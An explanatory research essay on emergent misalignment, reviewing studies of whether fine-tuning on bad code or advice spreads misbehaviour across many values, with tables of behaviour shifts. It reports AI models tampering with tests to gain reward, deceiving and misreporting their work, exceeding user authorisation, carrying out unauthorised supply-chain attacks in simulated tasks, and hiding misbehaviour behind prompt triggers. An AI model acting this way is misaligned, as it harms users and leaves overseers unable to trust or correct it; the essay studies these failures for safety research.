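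OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that training on bad advice also weakens good features. The feature that lost the most activity is most active at the start of each assistant reply. Restoring that feature alone brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. But many of the features that were best at repairing a misaligned model had little power to corrupt a healthy one when pushed the other way. If everything depended on a single axis from good to bad, the two effects should have been closer to opposites.

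### Keeping the fault narrow

It seems possible to make a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise decent, though ordinary training doesn't readily produce one. This suggests that bad behaviour in one area doesn't have to bring bad behaviour in the others.

Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that training reaches general misalignment more efficiently than narrow misalignment, and that general misalignment is also more stable. Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice while raising and lowering the size of the training steps over time in several patterns. No pattern produced a model that had learned the advice equally well and behaved much better elsewhere.

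Training against the shared direction has had mixed results. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) studied directions for character traits, or "persona vectors". According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), penalizing movement along a trait's direction fails because training finds other directions that express the same trait. Another team's milder penalty on misaligned features stopped working by the second pass through the data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports better results from blocking the relevant directions completely, which kept the misalignment from returning on a second pass.

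When training can produce a behaviour in several ways, the behaviour may have more than one dimension even if removing a single direction eliminates it. Training may have used that direction because it was the easiest to learn.

Retraining a model can also remove most of its broad misalignment while leaving more of the narrow fault that caused it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 training steps, only 0.5% of its answers were still misaligned. But at the end of the retraining, it was still more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code.

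### One direction or several

Researchers disagree about how similar the directions from different datasets are. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes Soligo and colleagues' models as converging on nearly the same direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models trained on bad code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found a largely distinct direction for each. The amount of overlap varied, and was greatest between code and medicine. Measurement error can't explain the differences, because estimates of the same direction from two halves of the data agreed almost perfectly (reliability of about 0.98).

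Removing one direction can work on many models even if each model has its own. Suppose training on bad code and training on bad car advice each push the hidden state along a direction with two equally large parts, one shared and one its own. The two directions are then 60° apart. Removing the first direction from a model trained on the second leaves 87% of the push but only half of the shared part. If the shared part causes the malice, the removal will look like a success even though most of the change remains.

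Behaviour also differs between datasets. Wang and colleagues' models fine-tuned on code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those fine-tuned on advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong answers recommended fewer illegal acts than those trained on obviously wrong ones. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering it towards one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's behaviour matched the effects of steering towards any single feature.

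*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation, in which harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart rather than bringing out a shared bad character. Many behaviours could then fail together because they all rely on that ability, and we would learn little from this about whether the values themselves are connected. One proposed test is to train a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep answering questionnaires as before when it plays other characters. If the assistant still became harmful, losing that ability wouldn't be necessary for emergent misalignment.

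### Eight behaviours scored separately

Domingues and colleagues have made the most direct count of dimensions so far. They fine-tuned eight models separately on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. They tested each one for eight kinds of bad behaviour using 3,202 questions, leaving out any about the subject it had been trained on.

They measured each change as a share of the room for things to get worse. If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, it has used up half of the remaining 80%, so the shift is 50%. The table gives the average shifts for five of the models. (CBRN stands for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

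| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Flattery | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 57% | 64% | 70% | 44% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 45% | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 58% | 22% | under 1% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8% | 43% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 0% |

The eight shifts had a participation ratio of 1.63, compared with 7.38 when Domingues and colleagues shuffled the data to break any connection between behaviours. One component accounted for 77.5% of the variation, and all eight behaviours rose along it. The second component (9.8%) mainly concerned deception, and the third (4.1%) weapons.

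This is good evidence that the behaviours are connected, but it probably overstates how closely. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before calculating the ratio, so most of the remaining variation was between models. Ministral changed a great deal on almost every behaviour and Qwen3.8 on almost none. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning may have missed much of the machinery that other models use. A model that hardly learns from its training data will score near zero on all eight behaviours, even if its values are independent.

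Like any participation ratio, this one gives little weight to small variances. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 20 percentage points on at least one behaviour, and deception usually differed most. Rates on the eight questions explained 79% of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28% of the variation in deception.

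Some of this separation may come from the scoring. Two language models judged the answers, and they agreed with a human much less often about deception and weapons than about most other behaviours. Those are also the two behaviours the common component explained worst. But each comparison with the human used only about 22 answers, so the difference in agreement is uncertain.

### Right together and wrong together

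Eight scores with pairwise correlations of about 0.75 would have roughly the same participation ratio as Domingues and colleagues' data. If those scores were normally distributed and a model passed each test half of the time, it would pass all eight tests 22% of the time, which is 56 times as often as the 0.4% expected if the scores were independent.

A model also fails all eight tests 22% of the time. The shared factor concentrates passes in some models and failures in others without making good behaviour more common, so the average model still passes four tests. The target becomes much larger, as in the earlier one-sided examples, but so does the region where a model fails every test.

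Joint failure is especially dangerous when people rely on one value to catch failures in another. An honest model that has harmed somebody by mistake will tell developers when they ask what it did and why. If honesty tends to fail along with the other values, developers lose this check when they need it.

There is also some experimental evidence that values can improve together. Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were still bad. As with the health advice, the improvement extended to subjects the new training didn't cover. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, though some didn't return all the way to their original level.

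This might be a return to earlier behavior rather than good behavior spreading from one area to others, since GPT-4o behaved well before it was trained on insecure code. A better test would start with a model that had never behaved well. The closest evidence Wang and colleagues cite is a 2024 study by Joshi and colleagues, in which fine-tuning a model on one set of facts could make it more truthful about unrelated facts.

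Another hint comes from the control models that Domingues and colleagues trained on good answers. These models' deception fell by 11% on the same scale, while their average on all eight behaviours improved by only about 2%. However, the original models almost never expressed hostility to humans and seldom wrote abusive content, so they had little room to improve there. Only Ministral got unexpectedly worse, shifting by 28% after training on secure code.

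### Faults that stay narrow

A model can also do well on most tests and badly on one. Gemma 4 31B is the clearest case in Domingues and colleagues' data. Fine-tuning left its rates of flattery, discrimination and invented facts nearly unchanged, but its deception rate rose from about 70% to 83% on questions chosen to elicit lies.

Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned *reward hacking*, getting a reward without doing the intended task. One was a version of o3-mini that cheated on about 80% of programming problems by tampering with the tests that checked its code. It scored 0% for misalignment on the main test, as did a GPT-4o trained on similar examples. But that test didn't detect that the cheating had spread to other behavior. Both models had become more likely to pretend they had used tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal.

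Their GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. About half of these recommended suicide in response to an ordinary request for help with a personal problem, and most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. Fine-tuning the model on harmless human-written data raised the rate as much as threefold, but almost all of the increase was in the same few areas. If the shared factor explained these answers, an increase in one kind would have come with an increase in every other kind.

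Commercial models can fail in a similar way. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model deceived more than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

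According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before a task was finished, which OpenAI calls laziness. Jain said that it is hard to get a model to push through obstacles and also stay within its limits. This looks like a two-sided requirement, since people want an assistant that is persistent enough to finish the job but not so persistent that it ignores their instructions. If one underlying trait drives both, training a model to push through obstacles will tend to make it worse at staying within its limits, and the two will be negatively correlated.

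Overstepping and misreporting, however, got worse together, which is the hardest kind of joint failure to notice. Neither press account gives scores, so we can't tell how much the changes in these behaviours differed.

Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes how the earlier GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, for instance because it judged the action harmless. The institute tested it without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it may have suspected that the targets weren't real. Still, it understood the rule it was breaking, so teaching it the rule again wouldn't have helped.

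### Situations unlike training

Wang and colleagues suggest that insecure code and bank robbery are connected through the many characters a model learns from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters most likely to give them, along with those characters' other habits. In human writing, someone who knowingly gives dangerous medical advice is often bad in other ways too.

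If that is right, the coupling comes from human text and should be most reliable in situations people have written about a lot. All the tests described here involve conversations, factual questions or computer tasks. People have written far less about anyone who can make a million copies of themselves or redesign an economy, so there is less reason to expect a model's values to stay connected in those situations.

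The coupling is less useful for the models people actually use, because developers have already selected them by testing. In the eight-test example, a model that has passed seven tests still has about a 5% chance of failing the last. If a developer releases only models that pass every test it thought to run, it has already used most of the information the shared factor provides, and the remaining faults are mostly those that don't occur with the others. Domingues and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuned models. Those with low or moderate rates of misaligned answers to Betley's questions differed most in which behaviours had gone wrong, while the worst models all looked much alike.

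Tests can also miss a fault that depends on context. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues, in which some common remedies for emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained the right trigger. The researchers could therefore infer little about how those models would behave outside the test set from their good behaviour across all of it.

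Looking inside the model may reveal misalignment that tests miss. The toxic persona feature was unusually active in the GPT-4o model that had learned reward hacking, even though that model scored perfectly on the main test. It also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, well before any misaligned answers appeared. But Wang and colleagues found this feature by studying models that were already openly malicious, and it may not activate in a model that is misaligned in a different way.

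An AI that cared slightly too much about approval could be such a case. It would have no reason to sound like a villain, and it might have nearly all the same habits as a good assistant.
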